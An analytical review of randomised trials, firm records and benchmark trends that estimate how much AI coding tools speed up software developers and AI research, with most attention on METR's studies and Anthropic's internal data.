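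The developers were much better at comparing tasks with one another than at estimating the overall speedup. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI correlated with the actual times at 0.59, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. A developer's opinion about which tasks suit AI may therefore be useful even when the overall estimate is wrong.

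People can also underestimate the gain. Peng and colleagues asked both of their groups how much Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity, and both gave an average of 35%, well below the measured effect. The control group had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot but gave the same average as the group that had used it, which suggests that the users may have relied more on a general impression of the tool than on their own experience. The freelancers had also done just one task, whereas METR's developers did 15 on average.

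### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it did not help
- they knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI's output was often unusable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again by hand. In a sample of recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but this did not make up for the time added.

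The evidence on ten other explanations was unclear. For example, developers may have done more than they had planned because AI made it easy. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, though this difference could be due to chance. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest, which counts against this explanation. Some may also have accepted slower work because it took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

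Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, which include cheating and switching to an unfamiliar editor. They saw AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task still had a slowdown of 24%. They warn that there were too few tasks to test any single explanation firmly.

One participant, the only active maintainer of a project that imitates a web browser, later described 19 tasks, nine of them done with AI. A performance problem that should have taken half an hour and a set of tests that should have taken an hour each took more than four hours with AI. The maintainer could not say how long these would have taken by hand. The AI kept failing to follow the project's conventions, so its work needed constant checking. The maintainer found it more fun to have the AI write repetitive code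 than to type it, but did not think it was faster.

On the tasks without AI, the same developer worked without distractions and knew the screen recorder was on. People may concentrate less on an ordinary day, so the trial's baseline may be somewhat too short for everyday work. The recorder also ran during the tasks with AI, but it may have affected them less because the developer spent some of that time waiting for the model.

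### Objections to the trial

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, so critics can argue that they had not learned to use the tools. METR trained them at the start and gave occasional advice, and those who had used Cursor before had a similar slowdown. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI also made little difference.

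These checks can't rule out a benefit from much longer practice. The only developer with more than 50 recorded hours of Cursor use was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported over 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. Including both brings the estimated effect for experienced users to about zero, but two people are too few to settle whether longer practice helps.

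The sample of 16 developers is small, but each of them did many tasks both with and without AI, so the trial measures the effect on this group better than one might expect from so few people. Three quarters of them were slower with AI. Treating the developers as a random sample of a larger population widens the interval somewhat. However, METR found them through its own contacts, online forums and popular projects, and no interval can account for how they differ from other developers. People who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to take part, since they would have had to do half of their tasks without it.

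Becker and colleagues agree that the developers' unusual expertise limits the result. The trial is strong evidence about experts working on code they know, but weak evidence about anyone else. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and one who was using an unfamiliar feature of a programming tool thought that AI had saved three hours. A newcomer to one of these projects would take much longer without AI, as METR's outside contractors did, and might well gain from the same AI.

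The result also reflects the tools of early 2025. The developers did most of the tasks that February and March, mainly working with a single AI model in an editor. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to speed up even these developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) thought that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, although selection effects had made their second trial an unreliable measure of the gain.

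### Trials by other researchers in 2025 and 2026

Later trials rarely measure the same thing. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, but a typical study used only five. The review concludes that the assistants can help, but the evidence does not support a simple answer for all settings.

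Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) is one of the most informative trials because it tracked what people chose to work on over six months. From March 2026, the company gave two months of free access to Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is short for finishing a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications, but they may also reflect task substitution.

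The control group could also use AI, which makes the comparison weaker than one between AI and no AI. Among those given free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared to 35% of the control group. The trial measures the effect of offering a particular tool, and could miss a substantial benefit for the people who use it most. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and found that these researchers produced more research than non-adopters. That difference doesn't show how much the agents contributed, because more productive researchers may have been quicker to try them.

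Other trials look for harms that appear only after the timed task ends. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers, in which those with AI understood the material less well, except when they used it for explanations instead of having it do the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study with 59 computer science students, those who used coding agents were productive but understood their code less well and then found it harder to extend. Timing only the first task would overstate the gain from AI in such cases. Lost skills can also distort a trial that assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. As Becker and colleagues note, if people get worse at working without AI, their baseline times rise and AI looks more helpful, even if they are no faster with it than before.

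The largest of these trials took place in August 2026 at an IT services company in India. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) registered a design that assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, or with a weaker or a stronger set of models. About 5,000 were expected to attend. The registration gives no results. Each participant had two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each, and the outcome was a score based on hidden tests. Because everyone had the same amount of time, the scores can't be converted directly into a time savings factor. Someone who scored twice as much with AI might have needed seven hours to reach that score without it, or might never have reached it.

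Bennett and colleagues removed tasks that the strongest model had solved at the first attempt, so the trial could understate how much AI helps with easier work. About 2,600 of the employees worked in roles such as sales and usually had no coding skills. The researchers thought it would be unfair and demotivating to make them program without AI, so they gave all of them access and assumed they would have scored zero without it. That is probably close to the truth for someone who has never programmed, but it would exaggerate the gain for a salesperson who could have solved one or two of the tasks alone.

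## Trials when people no longer want to work without AI

Experienced programmers can work without AI, unlike the non-programmers in the trial by Bennett and colleagues, but some now dislike doing so enough to avoid studies that require it. Researchers then struggle to recruit a control group, and the people who do take part may gain less from AI than those who stay away.

When researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, each participant has to do about half of them without it. Developers who work three times as fast with AI would need three times as long for that half, while those who gain nothing from AI would need no extra time. As tools improve, the extra time grows most for the developers they help most, which gives those developers the strongest reason to decline to take part. If enough of them decline, the measured gain could fall as the tools improve.

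The control group in a trial can also end up using AI even if no one refuses to work without it. In the social science trial by Anthropic, 25% of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code. Among the quantitative social scientists in its surveys, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. When the two groups use AI almost equally, the measured effect shrinks towards zero, whether AI helps or harms.

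### METR's second trial

Developers' refusal to work without AI became a serious problem when METR (2026) tried to update its early-2025 trial, in which tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Its 57 developers had a median of 10 years of experience. Ten were from the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones.

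METR kept the basic design of the first trial but paid the developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

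The estimates for both returning and new developers in the second trial show a speedup, but both intervals include no effect. Only ten of the original sixteen developers are in the second trial, so part of the change between the trials may reflect who came back. The small gain among the new developers is a little surprising, because some of them worked on smaller projects, and METR had found evidence that large, complex projects contributed to the original slowdown. But the difference between the new and returning developers could easily be due to chance.

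METR repeated its study and published the results, but it does not trust them as a measure of AI's effect. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more AI helped in early 2026 than a year earlier. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* incorrectly reported that METR could not repeat the study, and gave developers' refusal to take part as the reason.

### Missing developers and withheld tasks

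In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Leaving even one task out of a trial can hide most of the speedup from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup factor of 1.9. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the factor is 1. The geometric mean of the tasks' speedup factors, which gives each task equal weight, is 1.26 for all ten. Leaving out the tenth task lowers that to 1, a smaller drop but still large compared with the effects METR measured.

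The pay cut probably made this worse. At $50 an hour, a developer who does the 20-hour task by hand earns $900 more than one who does it in two hours with AI. At the old rate, the difference would have been $2,700. METR believes that selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, and that lower pay also contributed. It can't separate the two effects because expectations and pay both changed between the trials.

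METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect. This assumes that AI would have saved more time on the missing work than on the work in the trial. The assumption is plausible for the withheld tasks, since developers in the first trial had some idea which tasks suited AI, even though they badly overestimated the overall gain. It is less certain for the developers who declined to take part. People may refuse to give up AI because they find working without it tedious. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed them down on average.

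METR also notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose speedup may matter most for judging whether AI is accelerating AI research. Even if selection makes the estimated speedup a lower bound, the estimate could still be too high by chance. For the returning developers, the true effect on the tasks they submitted could be a speedup smaller than 18%, or even a slowdown.

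### Unfinished tasks and agents running in parallel

Some developers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if they were not allowed to use AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The effect on the result depends on which tasks people abandon. If they give up on tasks that turn out to be long, only the quicker ones remain in the control group, so the baseline is too short and the trial understates the gain. If they skip quick but boring tasks, the baseline may be too long. Adjusting for developers' advance forecasts helps only partly, because a forecast can't account for a task that proves unexpectedly hard.

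AI agents also made it harder for developers to report how long they had worked. Developers told METR that they often did something unrelated while an agent ran, which could take many minutes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on another project for 50 minutes while the agent runs, and then checks the result for 15 minutes. If the task takes an hour by hand, the speedup factor is 0.8 using elapsed time and 2.4 using active time.

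A developer who runs three agents for two hours and reports the elapsed time for each will report six hours of work. Active time is a better measure of effort, but developers may not remember it accurately after switching between several tasks, and they may forget the minutes they took to work out what an agent had been doing. Parallel work can also distort the baseline, because a developer who does a task without AI while waiting for an agent may be interrupted and take longer than normal.

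One solution is to assign half-days instead of individual tasks, as in the trial with robot programmers. Developers would not have to divide their time between tasks, but researchers would need to compare how much people completed in each half-day.

Other developers told METR that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. If any task in a trial may have to be done without AI, the trial is likely to miss tasks that people would attempt only with AI, so its result should be closer to the uplift on old tasks than on new ones. The quality of some developers' finished work also differed, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, and a comparison of times leaves this out. METR judged all these problems to be less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

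### How much the missing work could matter

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's public data to examine how AI's effect on task time varied across tasks and developers. It estimated that AI cut the time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and by 5% on the others.

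This supports METR's view that developers' expectations contain some information about where AI helps. But a cut-off of one hour saved also favors long tasks. A ten-hour task qualifies if the developer expects AI to save 10% of the time, while a 50-minute task doesn't qualify even if the developer expects to finish it in five minutes with AI. TFD tried several cut-offs and found larger differences with higher ones, so the difference between 5% and 12% depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

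TFD compared developers using a model that lets the effect of AI differ from person to person. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%. With only about 14 tasks per developer, the individual estimates are rough, and the highest of the 57 may be high partly by luck.

TFD then adjusted heuristically for selection, assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that AI helps them about as much as it helped those with the largest gains in the data. This gave a time saving of about 20%, or a speedup factor of 1.25. TFD deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup, did not calculate confidence intervals, and does not present the figure as a best guess.

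The assumed share of missing tasks is probably too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks they held back. But the assumed effect on the missing tasks could be far too low. The task that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI has a 90% saving, well above any of TFD's estimates. The table below shows the factor for a typical task (the geometric mean) if AI saved 6% on the tasks in the trial and more on the missing ones. The shares and savings for the missing tasks are illustrative.

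| Share of all tasks missing | AI saves 12% on missing tasks | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.46 | 3.26 |

The trial's data can't show which of these is closest to the truth. Researchers could narrow the range with a survey in which developers list the tasks they held back and forecast how long each would take. The forecasts would probably be too optimistic, but researchers could correct them using the tasks that have both a forecast and a recorded time.

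### METR's alternatives

METR listed six ways to keep measuring the effect of AI on productivity. One is to run shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people agree to work without AI and follow the rules. A developer who would not give up AI for months might give it up for two days. But such a short trial can't show how people improve with practice or change what they work on.

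Researchers could also give everyone the same task, which prevents developers from holding back the tasks that suit AI best. But developers would then no longer be doing their own work on a project they know well, and the result would depend on which task the researchers pick.

Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more reason to refuse to take part, since they might have to give up AI completely. METR also expects this design to be worse at detecting an effect, as in other trials that assign people instead of tasks.

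METR's other options do not require a no-AI group. Researchers can study records of real work, such as chat transcripts or public code, but without random assignment they can't easily separate the effect of AI from other differences. METR notes that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but this doesn't show how long the same code would have taken by hand. Questionnaires combined with studies of how people spend their time can cover heavy users who refuse to join trials, but people again have to imagine how long their work would take without AI. Tests of AI agents working alone need no participants, but they leave out the time people spend giving instructions and checking the results.

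According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, researchers are unlikely ever to repeat measurements like METR's now that AI is so common in software work. That may be too pessimistic for short trials with high pay, but it is plausible for long trials of people's ordinary work.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants all had eight hours of active time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster.

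Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, so it is more useful as a test of the method than as an estimate of how much better Fable 5 is for research in general.

The design avoids several problems of the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so heavy users have less reason to stay away, though they may still dislike using an older model. Participants can't hold back tasks, and a limit on active time accounts for agents working while people do other things. Comparing the time needed to reach the same result also turns a difference in quality into a difference in time.

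However, the factor depends on which result is compared. Suppose the group with the older model makes the script 30% faster after two hours and 50% faster after eight, while the group with the newer model reaches the same points after 1.5 and 4.4 hours. The factor is then 1.3 for the 30% target and 1.8 for the 50% target. No factor can be calculated for a target that only the newer model's group reaches. The factor also does not reflect how long the agents ran or how much computing power they used, because it counts only active time.

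When the baseline is an older model, the factor measures the gain from upgrading. That is the right comparison for a laboratory deciding whether to switch models, or for anyone asking whether each new model speeds up research more than the last. It does not show how long the task would take without AI. The factor could be 1.8 whether Opus 4.6 had made people ten times as fast as they were without AI or had not helped them at all.

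It is tempting to fill this gap by multiplying the factors from separate studies. For a single task done to the same standard, this works exactly. If T₀ is the time without AI, T₁ the time with the older model and T₂ the time with the newer one, then:

(T₀ / T₁) × (T₁ / T₂) = T₀ / T₂

The calculation is valid only if T₁ means the same thing in both studies. The 16 Anthropic employees who rated their uplift from Opus 4.6 gave an average of 2.52, and multiplying this by 1.8 gives about 4.5. But the employees were estimating their productivity across their own jobs, whereas the pilot timed other people on one optimisation task, so the 4.5 doesn't describe either group. Errors also multiply. If three factors in a chain are each 25% too high, their product is almost twice what it should be.

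Even accurate factors for one kind of work can't be applied to a whole job. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR gives a formula for the overall uplift U when AI speeds up only coding:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time people spent on coding before AI, g is the speedup factor for coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for doing less other work. The formula assumes that people divide their time optimally both before and after getting AI. METR does not know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tried a range.

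As an illustration, suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. An older model makes coding 4 times as fast, and a newer one makes it 1.8 times as fast again, for a total of 7.2. The table shows the overall uplift for three values of σ. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes U = g^β.)

| How coding combines with other work | Older model | Newer model | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only in fixed proportion (σ = 0) | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.10 |
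| Partly replaces other work (σ = 1) | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Easily replaces other work (σ = 2) | 2.50 | 4.10 | 1.64 |

Multiplying the two coding factors gives 7.2, far above the overall uplift in every row. If the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportion, the upgrade adds only 10%, because the older model has already made coding a small part of the week. The same upgrade adds much more if code can easily replace other work, because the researcher has moved most of the week into coding.

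To compare the models with unaided work as well as with each other, researchers could pay a few people well to do the same task without AI. These people might need far more than eight hours. If they had 40 hours and still did not match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, the baseline for that result would be more than 40 hours, and the speedup factor for Fable 5 on this task would be above 9.

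## Company records that compare output before and after AI

Companies keep records of finished work whether or not anyone is studying AI, so researchers can use them without asking people to give up their AI tools. The records usually show output, such as code merged or projects completed, rather than the hours it took. The baseline is either the company's own earlier output or the output of companies that adopted AI later.

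A simple way to estimate what a company would have produced without AI is to look at its own past output. Suppose a software firm merged 1,000 pull requests a month before it bought an AI tool and 1,300 a month a year later. Its output rose by 30%, but some of that increase would probably have happened without the tool, because firms also hire people and launch products. Economists try to account for such changes with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the firm's output with the change at firms that had not yet adopted the tool.

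Suppose a second firm had no AI tool that year, and its pull requests grew 10%, from 500 a month to 550. If the first firm's pull requests would also have grown 10% without AI, they would have reached 1,100 a month. The estimated effect of AI is then the increase from 1,100 to 1,300, or 18%.

This estimate is right only if the two firms would have grown at the same rate without the tool, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the firms grew at similar rates before adoption, but they can't observe how the first firm would have grown afterwards without the tool. If it bought the tool because it was about to launch a large product, it might have grown by 25% anyway, and the true effect would be 4%. If it bought the tool because its output was falling by 5% a year, the true effect would be 37%.

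### More code, but little more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this method to records from 718 firms. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different dates, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it. They argue that the dates differ partly for reasons unrelated to growth, because legal and security approval takes much longer at some firms than at others.

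They measured the effects of AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, separately from those of coding agents.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (could be chance) | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (could be chance) | 23% more |
| Tasks and projects completed | Slightly more (could be chance) | Slightly more (could be chance) |

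These averages cover whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools, so the effect on regular users is probably larger. Some engineers at the comparison firms presumably used chatbots on their own, and many firms probably had AI assistants before they bought agents. The 30% is therefore closer to a gain over the tools of the time than a gain over unaided work.

To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted completed items in Jira, a project management program. An item counts as complete once its code is in use. They could rule out an increase of more than 12% after firms adopted agents, so less than half of the 30% increase in code led to more finished work. Engineers might have taken on larger items, which a count would not show. To check, they used machine learning to predict how long each item would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. These predictions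 are themselves estimates of human time, and they might not reflect improvements in the quality of the finished work.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, in which another engineer checks a change before it goes into use. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Comparing output before and after AI can hide a real time saving. In an invented example, a team completes 100 changes a month, each of which takes three hours to write and one to review. An agent cuts the writing to two hours, but the code is harder to check, so a review now takes 1.2 hours. Active time per change falls from 4 hours to 3.2, a factor of 1.25. But if only the senior engineers can review code, and they have 100 hours a month for it, the team can finish only 83 changes a month, 17% fewer than before, until the firm finds more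 reviewers.

Flat output is therefore weak evidence that AI saves no time. Firms also did not make large job cuts. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. Any saved hours may have gone into other work, as with the Danish chatbot users.

### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger increase at a single company. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. The company gives the earlier period as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, while its trend analysis treats 2021–2024 as the flat period before the rise. Output per engineer was constant over those four years, so the baseline is nearly the same whether it covers 2024 alone or all four. Including 2025,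 when output was already climbing, would raise the baseline.

The comparison has no control group, but an ordinary upward trend is unlikely to explain the rise, because the average had been flat for four years. A change in who was contributing could still have raised the average. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if people who code only occasionally had stopped.

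Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Human review has become a bottleneck there too, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service.

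Some of the new code is also work that would not otherwise have happened. For example, Anthropic describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer from an eightfold increase in code how much faster researchers work overall. He estimated serial uplift, where a factor of 2 is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

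Kwa began with a standard economic formula in which the value of research depends on the amount of code and the amount of other work:

value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code increases by a factor of M and other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and half the time spent on coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

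That formula assumes σ = 1, where σ measures how easily code can replace other work. Kwa therefore tried other values of σ and calculated, for each one, how much AI must have sped up coding to produce eight times as much code.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
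| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ, because the total amount of code limits the possible combinations of σ and coding speedup. When σ is low, researchers move time out of coding as it gets faster, so only a very large speedup could produce eight times as much code. When σ is high, they move time into coding, and a modest speedup is enough. The results agree so closely partly by luck, because the calculation is least sensitive to σ when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

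The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa set it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and acknowledged substantial uncertainty about it. By the first formula, an uplift of exactly 2 would require researchers to have spent a third of their time coding before AI. A β of 30% gives an uplift of 1.87, and a β of 70% gives 4.29.

The quality of the code matters just as much. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is longer than necessary by a factor of 1.83, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold. From that figure, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, using a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code.

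Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the next quarter and 8 times the quarter after that, although he had heard that the newer models were not much wordier. But he also notes that researchers who work very fast may stop reading their code, which could let it become more bloated.

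He also worries about what the code is for. At METR, he has seen people use AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check, or to diagram how its tasks depend on one another. People may also write more code because it is fun to do with AI. His model assumes that people divide their time optimally, so it would overvalue some of this code.

Nate Rush, who co-led METR's early-2025 trial, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of about 1.6 by the first formula. Rush also questioned whose output the average describes. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which could be too low because it assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also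 made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift from the first formula would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The disagreement is mostly about facts that Anthropic could check. The company could take a random sample of recent code changes, ask engineers which ones they would have written by hand, and have some of them rewritten as briefly as possible. Comparing the results with those from a 2024 sample would show how much of the eightfold increase is useful code.

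### An earlier trend as the baseline

Code is only one input to AI research, so METR also looked at how fast the research produced better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent progress with its trend from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

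The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

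Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. After also considering other evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

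Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models also make it much less likely that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate, as one could argue from public models alone. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the points well.

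Anthropic's earlier trend may be too slow a baseline. Commenting on METR's findings in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change. Anthropic had no such speedup that year, so its acceleration in late 2025 could be the same effect arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

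If that is right, continuing Anthropic's old trend gives a poor estimate of what would have happened without AI assistance. This is the parallel trends problem again, and a comparison with OpenAI can't fully solve it, because OpenAI's researchers use AI too. Anthropic's engineers also had coding agents for most of 2025, so the old trend already includes some help from AI. That would make the measured acceleration smaller than the full gain over having no AI.

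The choice of earlier period affects the estimated acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research as its baseline. METR compared recent progress with a whole 19-month period. If the fastest sustained rate was 1.2 times the rate over that period, an acceleration of 1.9 times falls to about 1.6 times under the threshold's definition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

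### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI, Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% is a judgement rather than a calculation. METR was confident that the computing power used to train models had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of how much AI had contributed and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably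 the biggest cause of the speedup.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability developers get from the same computing power), other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic, but that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

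METR saw far more than any other outside group has described seeing, and the redactions don't make the estimate wrong. Readers can still judge the 1.9 much better than the 80%, because METR published the benchmark analysis but not its main reasons for crediting AI.

### Converting output into hours

None of these records measures how much human time AI saved. METR's assessment is the furthest from doing so, because computing power also improves models, and faster researchers may still have to wait for their experiments to run.

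Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher speed to the power of 0.55, with computing power making up the rest. To double the pace, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast. If AI were responsible for the whole increase in pace, METR's estimate of 1.9 would correspond to a researcher speedup of 3.2, and the 1.4 to one of 1.8.

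Cotra gets much higher numbers for how much researchers would have to speed up to double overall progress. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to speed up by the square of that two- to threefold increase, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but she calls it very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, though METR gave those polls little weight.

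| Record | Result | What has to be assumed to get human time |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, code at 718 firms | 30% more lines with agents | Engineers worked the same hours, and the extra lines would have taken as long by hand as the old ones |
| Anthropic, code per contributor | 8 times as much | How much of the code is useful, and how researchers now divide their time |
| METR, growth in benchmark scores | About 1.9 times as fast | AI's share of the acceleration, and how much progress depends on researchers rather than computing power |

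The firm-level study needs the fewest assumptions. Its 30% corresponds to a speedup factor of 1.3 for writing code, not counting any extra time for review. For Anthropic, even a precise count of useful code would leave the speedup per hour of coding uncertain, because it also depends on how much of their time researchers now spend coding. In Kwa's model, the speedup factor is about 23 if they spend 17% of their time on coding and about 5 if they spend 83%. A few weeks of time records from Anthropic's researchers would narrow that range considerably.

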